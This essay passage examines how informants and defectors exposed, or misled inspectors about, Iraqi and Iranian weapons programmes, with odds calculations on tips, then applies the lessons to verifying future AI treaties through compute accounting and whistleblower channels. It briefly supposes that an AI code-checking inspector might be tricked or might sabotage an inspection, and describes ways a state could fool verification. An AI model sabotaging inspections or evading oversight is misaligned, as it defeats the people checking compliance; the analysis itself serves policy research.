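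Kamel's defection prompted Iraq to disclose more before he had told the inspectors anything. Iraqi officials had to assume he would talk, so they took the inspectors to a chicken farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and blamed Kamel for hiding them. Iraq also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that in 1990 it had begun a crash programme to make a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel. Kamel does not deserve all the credit, because Iraq had already admitted in July to producing the biological agents, after the inspectors traced its imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria.

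When the inspectors interviewed Kamel in Amman that month, he confirmed much of Iraq's past weapons work. But he said Iraq had destroyed its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its missiles. The inspectors could not easily check this, because Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons without letting them watch.

Over the next seven years, people mostly remembered the alarming part of Kamel's account. In 2002, American officials who favoured war cited his defection as proof that inspectors could miss a great deal, but did not mention that he thought the weapons were gone. The transcript became public only weeks before the invasion. The Senate committee later found that Iraq had indeed destroyed its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes during the 1990s (Kerr, *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*).

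Kerr also describes a CIA study of Iraq's view of the affair, which found that Iraq handed over the documents in a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. Iraq expected some credit, but the documents confirmed that it had been lying, and the inspections became more intrusive. Saddam concluded that the United States was using the weapons as a pretext to remove him. Iraq later stopped cooperating, and the UN withdrew its inspectors in December 1998.

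Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days. He had hoped to replace Saddam, his father-in-law, so critics of exiles had good reason to distrust him. But his least welcome statement, which did nothing to help his cause, was broadly true.

### The Iraqi exiles and Curveball

The INC's informants varied widely in quality. *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019) is sympathetic to the group but goes through the Senate committee's report on it source by source. The first defector, whom the committee called Source One, was accurate about ordinary military sites and told his interviewers that he was only guessing about others. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, then passed on their own extrapolations as if he had said them. Source Eighteen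 claimed to be a nuclear engineer but described types of reactor that do not exist. He kept going to the bathroom, apparently to read his notes, and the DIA dropped him at once.

Source Two did much more damage. He was an Iraqi major who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and he passed a lie detector test. The DIA broke off contact in March 2002, after he defied the agency's instructions by taking part in an INC media event. In May it formally warned that he was a fabricator, and it believed the INC had coached him. But it did not withdraw the reports it had already issued. Within months, analysts at the CIA and the DIA overlooked the warning and used his story again. The story went into the main intelligence estimate of October 2002 and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

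The same estimate used a second INC source, who described a new building that might be part of a revived nuclear programme. Kerr writes that an American-led survey team examined the site after the invasion and found no evidence of nuclear work. The CIA and the DIA came to believe that the source had never been there.

The most damaging informant, Rafid Ahmed Alwan, did not come from the INC. Alwan, an Iraqi whom intelligence officers code-named Curveball, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he knew of mobile plants making biological weapons. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) describes how little the CIA could do to test this claim. The Germans would not let the agency question him, and the one American official who met him doubted that he was who he said he was. He spoke in Arabic and English, the Germans wrote down his answers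 in German, and the DIA translated them into English.

Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said he had warned his superiors about Curveball several times. A presidential commission later heard that, in a phone call around midnight before Powell's speech, an officer warned CIA director George Tenet against relying on Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the officer remembered Tenet answering "yeah, yeah" and saying he was exhausted. Tenet and his deputy did not recall such warnings.

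In the speech, Powell told the Security Council that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness. Source Two was one of them.

UN inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November 2002, checked Curveball's story three days after the speech. They searched the site he had described and found a wall blocking the path where he said trucks drove in and out of a building. Their samples showed no biological agents. The invasion went ahead the following month, and the CIA did not formally withdraw Curveball's reports until 2004. He stayed in Germany, and in 2011 he said publicly that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam.

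The INC's part in this is easy to exaggerate. Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate committee, and four other Republican members wrote in a dissent that the group's information "played little role" in judgements about Iraq's weapons, according to the newspaper report *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*. Orton goes further, quoting a finding that the defectors showed no sign of lying on purpose. This finding contradicts the conclusion Rockefeller described, and it may well be part of the dissent, since the quotation comes from near the end of the Senate report. The committee's Democrats pointed out that the INC had also sent information directly to the Pentagon's leadership and the vice president's office. The report did not cover that route, so the dissent can be right only about formal intelligence reports.

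The INC was more reliable on subjects its people had experience with. During the invasion, its information helped American forces avoid bombing hospitals, and its description of Saddam's internal security services was largely correct.

The Iraqi cases therefore support the warning about exile groups, but they support Kerr's view more strongly. Source Eighteen did no harm because somebody questioned him properly. Curveball and Source Two did great harm because officials treated unchecked stories as findings, in one case after their own colleagues had rejected the source. Deiseroth's proposal to offer informants asylum also looks less simple. Vanunu went to prison after telling the truth, but a country that protects informants will also attract some people who mainly want protection, and Curveball, who lied, was allowed to stay in Germany.

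### One source counted twice

A simple calculation shows how much an inspectorate can learn from a tip. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often tips about nuclear sites are right.

Suppose inspectors have some reason to suspect 1,000 places, and 50 of them, or 5%, are undeclared nuclear sites. Suppose also that informants report 60% of the real sites and 10% of the innocent ones. A real site is then six times as likely to be reported as an innocent one. The inspectors receive tips about 30 real sites and 95 innocent ones, so 30 of the 125 reported places, or 24%, are real.

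The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by six gives odds of 6 to 19, which is a probability of 6 in 25, or 24%.

If a second tip about the same place comes from an informant who found the site separately, the inspectors can multiply the odds by six again, to 36 to 19, which is a probability of about 65%. But if the second informant heard about it from the first, or a single intelligence service briefed them both, the second tip adds nothing and the probability is still 24%. Inspectors who count it anyway will believe the site is probably real when the odds are about three to one against.

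They often will not know whether the two tips share an origin. Even a modest suspicion of a shared origin should lower their confidence a good deal, as the table shows. The table assumes that a copied tip always appears, whether or not the site is real.

| What the inspectors have | Chance that the site is real |
|---|---|
| No tip | 5% |
| One tip | 24% |
| Two tips, with an even chance that the second is a copy | 31% |
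| Two tips, with a one-in-ten chance that the second is a copy | 52% |
| Two separate tips | 65% |

It matters who told the NCRI about Natanz, even though the site was real. The IAEA had probably received its coordinates from the United States before the exiles named it in August 2002. If the exiles had found Natanz by themselves, their announcement was valuable confirmation. If they got it from someone who had seen the American findings, the agency still had only one source. Counting that source twice would have done no harm at Natanz, but the same habit would make inspectors equally confident about a false report. Powell's claim that other sources supported Curveball had much the same flaw. There is no proof that Source Two copied Curveball's story, but the DIA had already judged Source Two a fabricator, so his account added no support.

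Knowing where a tip came from also helps inspectors interpret its mistakes. Someone who had worked inside Lashkar Ab'ad would probably not have reported centrifuges where Iran was using lasers. A builder or neighbour could easily have made that mistake and might still have been right about the location.

An inspection is far more informative than another tip. Suppose a visit with sampling finds traces at 90% of real sites and gives a false alarm at 1% of innocent ones. If the chance that a site is real starts at 24%, a positive result raises it to about 97%, and a clean result lowers it to about 3%.

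A tip is evidence because it raises the chance of a violation from 5% to 24%, which gives inspectors a reason to visit that place before others. A 24% chance easily justifies a letter or a visit, but not a public accusation, which would be wrong about three times out of four, and still less a war.

### The violations nobody reported

Judging informants by the famous cases overstates how reliably they expose violations, because the people who kept quiet are not in the record. Iran began its centrifuge programme in 1985, and no exile or insider publicly exposed any of its enrichment sites until August 2002. During those 17 years Iran also separated plutonium in Tehran, and the NCRI did not mention it, although it claimed to have a network reaching into the regime.

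Some insiders, such as the spies Rouhani blamed or the CIA's agents in A. Q. Khan's network, may have talked privately. But if they reported Iran's early work, the information did not reach the public, and there is no sign that the IAEA received it in time to act.

Rotblat's argument that a nuclear project needs too many people to stay secret applies best to the project's last stages, because a workshop needs far fewer people than a factory for 50,000 centrifuges. The NCRI noticed the programme when Iran started digging two enormous pits, and by then the research was well advanced.

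Romania's safeguards breaches stayed secret until its government fell. Rockwood notes in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the country's new rulers told the IAEA about the breaches, which came before the agency's board in 1992.

Inspectors should therefore treat the absence of a tip as only weak evidence that a place is innocent. In the example with 1,000 places, no tip arrives about 20 of the real sites and 855 of the innocent ones, so the chance that an unreported place is real falls from 5% to 2.3%. This drop depends on somebody speaking up about most real sites. In a country where fear keeps nearly everyone quiet, and informants come forward about only one real site in ten, an unreported place still has a 4.6% chance of being real, so silence offers little reassurance.

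### What the IAEA may do with outside information

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) defines third-party information as anything that another state, an organisation or an individual volunteers about a country. An exile group's briefing therefore qualifies, as would a letter from an engineer. Press reports and satellite images count separately as open sources.

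Third-party information, such as tips from exile groups and insiders, is a very small part of what the agency receives. States send it around 700,000 entries a year in their nuclear accounts, and only about 150 reports of refused nuclear purchases. The agency says it has found some third-party information accurate and some not credible.

Agency staff with the relevant expertise assess whether a tip's source is credible, the technical details make sense, and the matter concerns anything the state has to report. If they follow up the tip, they always begin by approaching the state. They may then ask for clarification in a letter, carry out an inspection, or use the wider access that an Additional Protocol allows. A tip gives the agency no new right of entry, so in a country without that protocol inspectors still depend mostly on an invitation, as they did at Natanz.

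Laura Rockwood, a lawyer at the agency until 2013, argues that its authority to look for undeclared material comes from the safeguards agreements themselves. Between 1991 and 1993, she writes, the board confirmed this authority and the agency's right to use all relevant information. Inspectors had recently visited Iraq's declared sites without detecting its secret weapons programme. She adds that the drafters of the standard safeguards agreement considered and rejected limiting inspections to material that the state itself reported.

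Several governments reopened the issue in 2012, when the agency was preparing to extend its "state-level concept" to all countries. Under this concept, inspectors consider everything they know about a country as a whole and concentrate their work where the risk seems greatest. Russia led the opposition and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, questioned whether third-party information would make safeguards biased and subjective. Rockwood was surprised, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a recognised nuclear power, has no such agreement. Other states also worried that the agency would make political judgements about them in secret.

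The Russian ambassador Grigory Berdennikov raised the fullest objections at a conference in Vienna. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Berdennikov (2014) accepted that the agency may use all relevant information, but said nothing guaranteed its authenticity. He warned that interested parties could invent allegations to put pressure on a country, in matters that sometimes involved war and peace. Intelligence services might also use the inspectors to test their own secret reports, turning the safeguards department into "their branch". He wanted the agency to disclose where its information came from, defend it in open discussion at the board, and use third-party information only if the provider handed it over officially and openly.

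After Iraq, the first of these fears was clearly justified. Berdennikov was also right that a state cannot properly answer an accusation without knowing what it rests on. But his remedy would have kept the inspectors away from Natanz, because it required information to be both open and official. The American briefing in 2002 was not open, and the NCRI's press conference was not official. Disclosing the origin of information would also expose any insider to the government he had informed on. Israel, a democracy, punished Vanunu severely, and an insider in a less democratic state might fare worse.

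Some states took the narrower position that the agency may follow up signs of undeclared work but may not look for them. Rockwood answered that people who don't look for something are unlikely to find it. In its 2014 document, the agency left its use of third-party information essentially unchanged but promised to keep the board informed.

### A sound order for handling a tip

The agency could meet much of Berdennikov's concern about false allegations without naming its informants. The cases from Iraq and Iran suggest this order of work:

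1. Record what the informant saw separately from what anyone thinks it means. The DIA's analysts failed to do this with Source One.
2. Find out how the informant knows, and whether earlier tips could have come from the same place. One or two members of staff can hold the informant's name and tell their colleagues only how good the access was.
3. Check whatever is possible without alerting the state, using satellite archives, company registers, trade records and the agency's own files.
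4. Plan the approach to the state before asking the first question, because the question is itself a warning. A huge plant will still be there in six months. At a small workshop, inspectors should ask for access and samples in the same letter, and leave out any detail that could identify the informant.
5. Inspect, take samples and let the state explain the results.
6. Report to the board what the inspectors found, and keep the informant's claims out of the findings unless the inspectors have confirmed them.
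7. If the tip proves false, withdraw it from every document that used it. The DIA's warning about Source Two was correct and came nine months before Powell's speech, but nobody had removed his story from the files.

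## What insiders and exile groups could reveal about a breach of an AI agreement

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits how powerful an AI model anyone may build, so nobody can report a breach of one yet. Governments have mostly agreed to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in late September the two countries announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised to meet by November. The official wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), covers an exchange of views and a channel for discussing incidents, but sets no limits.

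After a White House meeting, several AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others have also signed ten principles for responsible development (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The nearest thing to a treaty is the proposed "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants other governments to agree when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. One of its four aims is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

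### What an agreement might limit

The fullest draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit training, the process in which thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers over weeks or months. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations in total and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Several models from 2025 had already exceeded the higher limit.

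The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Finally, the draft restricts research into training methods that would produce better models from the same number of chips.

Other agreements could be much looser. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. A state or company could break that rule by reporting a false test result, without hiding any building.

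### The Natanz claims applied to AI

The exiles' claims of August 2002 have fairly close equivalents for a secret AI project, though different people would be in a position to make them.

| Claim or gap in 2002 | Equivalent for AI | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| A secret site near Kashan | An undeclared data centre | Neighbours, builders, satellite analysts |
| A desert-reclamation cover story | A data centre registered as a warehouse | Builders, local officials |
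| Two construction firms and a finishing date | Contractors for the building, power and cooling | The contractors' staff |
| A front company and its director | A firm buying AI chips for a hidden customer | Suppliers, customs officers |
| A governor's office kept in the dark | A power company given no reason for a huge new connection | The power company's staff |
| Work missing from personnel records | Researchers who stop publishing and have no visible job | Former colleagues |
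| The purpose of Natanz, which the exiles did not understand | Whether the chips are training a banned model | The project's engineers and managers |
| Uranium tests at Kalaye Electric, which the exiles did not mention | A false declaration about a run in a known data centre | Staff who carried out or supervised the run |

An exile group with contacts in the right town could learn much of what is in the first six rows. Only an insider could provide the information in the last two, and the exiles of 2002 also fell short on that kind of information.

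Chip deliveries may be the best lead for outsiders. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips and that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines needed to print them. If someone at a distributor reports a large order going to an unknown firm, inspectors can therefore check the report against the manufacturers' records. This will work less well as China builds up its own supply chain.

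How useful it is to learn a secret site's location depends on how the agreement is written. Iran broke no rule by building Natanz in secret. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared group of more than 16 H100s would be a breach even if nobody had switched the chips on. A builder who knew only that the racks were full of AI chips could report a violation without understanding what the chips were for.

How easily a data centre can be found also depends on its size. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find ones with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

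By one estimate, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> operations. On the same assumptions, 100 chips would need about four months and 1,000 about 12 days. A state could therefore break the main limit at a site that fits inside an ordinary building, which satellites might well miss. An electrician or a chip supplier would be more likely to notice the site than a neighbour.

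Banned research could be even smaller in scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models had been developed with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to be sure of a result would eventually need more chips and run a greater risk of discovery.

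### Why nobody can see a data centre's use from above

Satellite images can show a data centre's size, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not what its chips are calculating. The same chips can train a new model, run an existing one to answer users' questions, or simulate the weather, and the operator can switch between these tasks without altering the building.

The shape of the buildings helped analysts identify Natanz, but two data centres that look identical could be doing entirely different work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar problem with two Russian missiles that looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on all sides would accept.

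Instruments at the site can give some clues. Training a model usually requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, at least with 2025 methods. Inspectors could therefore monitor the traffic between chips, or insist on slow cables that make large training runs impractical. Patterns of power use also vary with the kind of work, but Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

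### What could replace particle sampling

In Iran, inspectors could test an insider's claim by weighing cylinders and wiping surfaces for uranium. For AI, the closest match to the weighing is a method that Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. It would work roughly like this:

1. Sensors record how much power the chips use. Multiplying the power by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy, and adding this up over time, gives an estimate of all the work done.
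2. The operator declares every run and keeps its code and data.
3. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared runs on computers they trust, and check that they get the same results.
4. They add up the operations the declared runs needed and compare this with the total from the sensors. A large gap suggests that the chips also did something else.

Inspectors can catch a false declaration by repeating only a small part of a run. If an operator falsified 5% of the pieces, inspectors who repeated 60 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false piece. They would still need to recognise it as false, and an operator might design code and data to fool the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved research problem.

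Results reported honestly may not match exactly either. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. At least for running finished models, Baker and colleagues think there are fairly simple fixes, such as using whole numbers throughout.

A more serious problem is the margin of error. On the assumptions behind the MIRI figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform more than eight times the banned number of operations in a day. Even if inspectors could account for a year of its work to within 1%, which would be very good, the missing 1% would leave room for about 30 banned runs. In Iran, a much smaller gap in the accounts was useful because any undeclared use of the gas was a breach.

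An AI run also leaves no dust for inspectors to find, and it leaves useful records only if somebody makes and keeps them. So inspectors would have to install sensors, or arrange for chips to log their own activity, before the violation happened.

Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of permitted training runs for undeclared methods. A state might develop a method in a small secret laboratory and then need a large, monitored data centre to make full use of it. An unfamiliar method there would point to banned research elsewhere, just as particles at Natanz pointed to enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. A state that kept everything in secret data centres would avoid this check.

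None of the technical checks is ready for use against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round both the built-in chip features and the separate sensors until researchers have made substantial progress. Precise monitoring might also need millions of devices, one for every chip. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it would take another two to five years to develop chips secure enough to be monitored without gathering them in supervised sites. In June 2026 Scher still listed checks on chip use among the methods needing significant research, and whistleblowers and interviews among those that would be straightforward to set up.

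### What the proposals ask of whistleblowers

Early proposals gave whistleblowers little space. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed them in one line, alongside satellites and customs data, under "national technical means", the arms-control term for a state's own methods of watching others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposed asylum for whistleblowers and reporting channels that could withstand intense state surveillance. It rated such programmes highly feasible within a year.

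In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements. According to IAPS, an AI policy institute whose staff contributed to the report, they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The AI Whistleblower Initiative recommended the report in its newsletter for including whistleblowing as a method of international verification.

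Baker and colleagues give whistleblowers a larger role, as one of six "layers" of verification. Any one layer, if fully built, could in principle verify an agreement on its own. Three layers are technical and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers also support one another. For example, a state would need engineers to tamper with a sensor, and any of them could reveal the tampering.

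The paper also addresses the problem with Rotblat's monitoring offices, where the secret police could watch the door. Encrypted messages don't help someone whose computer the state has already broken into, or who works in view of a camera. So the paper proposes that companies regularly send many relevant employees to a building the inspectors control. Each visit would last the same time, so that nobody could spot the person who had something to report.

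During the visit, an employee could read the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work, on a computer screen that neither the company's representative nor the inspectors' could see. The inspectors would take only a short digital fingerprint of the declaration, to check that the company had submitted the same text elsewhere. An engineer might not know that their employer was breaking a treaty, but could notice that a declared run had used different code from what they wrote. Such a check would have been useful in Iran, where a chemist who saw uranium declared as a "process loss" might have known that it was still in use.

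Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state can weaken this approach by choosing loyal people and telling each of them very little. The state could also send the wrong employees, but inspectors could check names against published papers and ask questions that only a real specialist could answer. Any impostor could also become an informant.

The MIRI draft puts similar ideas into treaty language. Governments would have to protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, along with their family, and offer them asylum. Contracts that forbid such reports would be void, and mistreating a whistleblower would breach the agreement. The protection covers suppliers, officials and "other persons with material information", so a member of an exile group could probably claim it.

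Under the draft, a credible report could lead to an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, whereas Iran took six months to open Natanz. But an executive council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, so inspectors there would need consent almost as much as they did in Iran.

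The treaty on chemical weapons goes further and gives states no right to refuse such an inspection, but Scher points out that no state has ever demanded one. In his 2026 catalogue of 28 methods, he judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect secret projects, which is the strongest endorsement of whistleblowers so far. This is an informed opinion, because nobody has tested any of these methods on a real AI agreement, and it partly reflects how undeveloped the alternatives are.

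### How many people have to keep the secret

Whistleblowers are useful only if enough people know about a violation. Suppose that each person who knows has the same small chance, *p*, of revealing it in a given year, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people reveals it that year is then 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which rises as *n* grows.

No one has measured *p* for secret AI projects, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.05%, or one person in 2,000 each year. Three of the rows use Baker and colleagues' counts of the contributors that developers named for well-known models.

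| People who know | Chance of a leak in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,254 (Google's Gemini) | 47% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 78% |
| 529 (Meta's Llama 3) | 23% | 55% |
| 287 (OpenAI's GPT-4) | 13% | 35% |
| 100 | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

A state that plans to cheat for several years should expect to be exposed if 1,000 insiders know about it, but it can be fairly confident of keeping the secret if only ten do.

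AI companies are now automating the research that those people do. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Burnham said the next day that AI development might soon involve few people or none. OpenAI's figure measures how much AI its researchers use, and doesn't show that the company needs fewer researchers. But a state that wanted to keep a project small could use the same agents in place of staff.

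Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but few experts or none. Baker and colleagues think some people would still be involved, including the leaders who order the work and the staff who build and maintain the data centre. If so, the likely informant would be a technician who knows only that the building exists, rather than a researcher who understands the model. Inspectors would receive more reports like those about Natanz, which gave the site's location but not its purpose.

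A smaller group can be as likely to leak as a larger one if each person is more likely to talk. If good legal protection and rewards raised *p* tenfold, to 0.5%, 100 people would produce the same 39% chance of a leak as 1,000 did before. Baker and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove this training, but the people who removed it could talk.

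The model's main weakness is that it assumes people decide independently, when they share an employer, face the same police and often hold the same beliefs. Suppose that half of all secret projects are so well controlled that nobody ever talks, while in the other half each person has a 0.1% chance of talking each year. The average is still 0.05%, but the chance of a leak from 1,000 people over three years falls from 78% to 48%, and it can never pass 50% however long the inspectors wait.

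The model also treats everyone as equally well informed. A project may employ 1,000 people, of whom only 20 know that it breaks an agreement. But the published lists of contributors leave out builders, suppliers and accountants, who may know enough to raise suspicion. A leak also achieves nothing if the recipient does not act on it, as happened with the letter about Matrix Churchill.

Iran's history offers a rough check on the assumed leak rate of 0.05% per person a year. Its enrichment programme ran for 17 years before anyone exposed it publicly. At the assumed rate, a group of 100 would have had a 43% chance of keeping the secret that long, and a group of 1,000 almost no chance. The rate is therefore believable if few people knew about the early work. If many knew, the true rate in Iran must have been much lower, and it could be just as low in another country where people fear the police.

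### The protection AI insiders have

Existing whistleblower law mostly covers employees who report their employers. Scher and colleagues note that a recital of the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. In 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative was following two bills in the United States: California's SB 53, which it presented as a renewed attempt at AI transparency, and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, meant to protect whistleblowers and strengthen internal reporting.

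Measures like these could help someone who discovers that a company has hidden a dangerous test result. They offer much less to an engineer who finds that their own government is secretly breaking a treaty. Internal reporting sends the information towards the people responsible. The EU rule covers breaches of an EU law and would not automatically cover breaches of an international agreement. An engineer who went to a foreign government or an international body might also face charges of revealing state secrets or spying, as Vanunu did, and would be tried in the courts of the state they had accused.

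Nuclear insiders have the same problem. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards do not protect informants from their own governments, so any protection has to come from that country's law.

Insiders often suffer serious consequences for speaking out, even in countries with legal protection. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers they studied suffered retaliation, and that four of the 30 received death threats. Most of the cases were American. The sample comes from lists of famous whistleblowers, so it may overstate how common retaliation is, because dramatic punishment attracts attention. It also leaves out people who were too frightened to speak.

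At least 90% of the people in that sample worked for the organisation they exposed, which fits the view that outsiders rarely know enough. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80% made their last report outside it. That is a reason to give AI staff an international channel even if a national one exists, since many will turn to the international one only after their own country's officials have ignored them.

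Asylum is the main protection available to people who report their own state. The 1951 Refugee Convention covers those with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", but Scher and colleagues think states may have to amend or supplement it to ensure it covers AI whistleblowers. The United States has made special arrangements before. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Beri and Baker suggest using S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants.

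But asylum protects only people who can leave. A government running a secret AI project could take its engineers' passports or watch their families. The MIRI draft therefore covers relatives and provides for safe travel documents, though these protections would depend on cooperation from the state the whistleblower had just accused.

### Planted tips, spying and state secrets

A country could invent a tip to get inspectors into a rival's data centre, and it could gain from the visit even if the tip proved false. This danger is greater for AI than for uranium because AI secrets are easier to carry away. A visitor to Natanz could not leave with a centrifuge hall, but the numbers that make up a finished AI model fit on a few disks, and a useful research idea may be short enough to state in a sentence.

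The proposals therefore limit what informants and inspectors can take. Baker and colleagues would have both sides agree in advance on what an employee may disclose and what inspectors may ask, and would forbid the transfer of models or code. They suggest paying rewards only for claims that inspectors have independently confirmed. The MIRI draft requires both countries involved to approve the inspectors, and caps these inspections at 20 a year in any one country. The cap limits harassment, but a state could use up the inspections by arranging a few false tips about itself.

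Automated checks might further reduce the risk of spying. Scher describes an AI that reads a company's code and tells the inspectors only whether the code breaks the rules. But then each side has to trust the AI, and he notes that someone might trick it or that it might try to sabotage the inspection.

The MIRI draft requires the agreement's technical body to keep whistleblowers' identities secret and reveal them only when strictly necessary. It also requires the body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. These rules are in tension, and an engineer in either country would have good reason to ask which one takes precedence. Exempting informants' names and other identifying details from the second rule would fix this fairly easily.

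Governments will also object that some AI work is a legitimate military secret. The draft partly accommodates this objection by allowing more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners at sensitive sites. But Scher and colleagues most want whistleblowers at military sites, because they expect foreign intelligence to struggle there. Asking soldiers and intelligence staff to report to an international body may be the hardest part of such a treaty to negotiate. Scher and colleagues hesitate over paying for reports, because governments may see it as paying citizens to betray their country.

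States might more readily accept a narrower right that lets their staff answer one agreed question, such as whether a site has ever trained a model above the limit, but keeps everything else secret. An honest state would lose little, because it would already have told the other parties that the answer was no.
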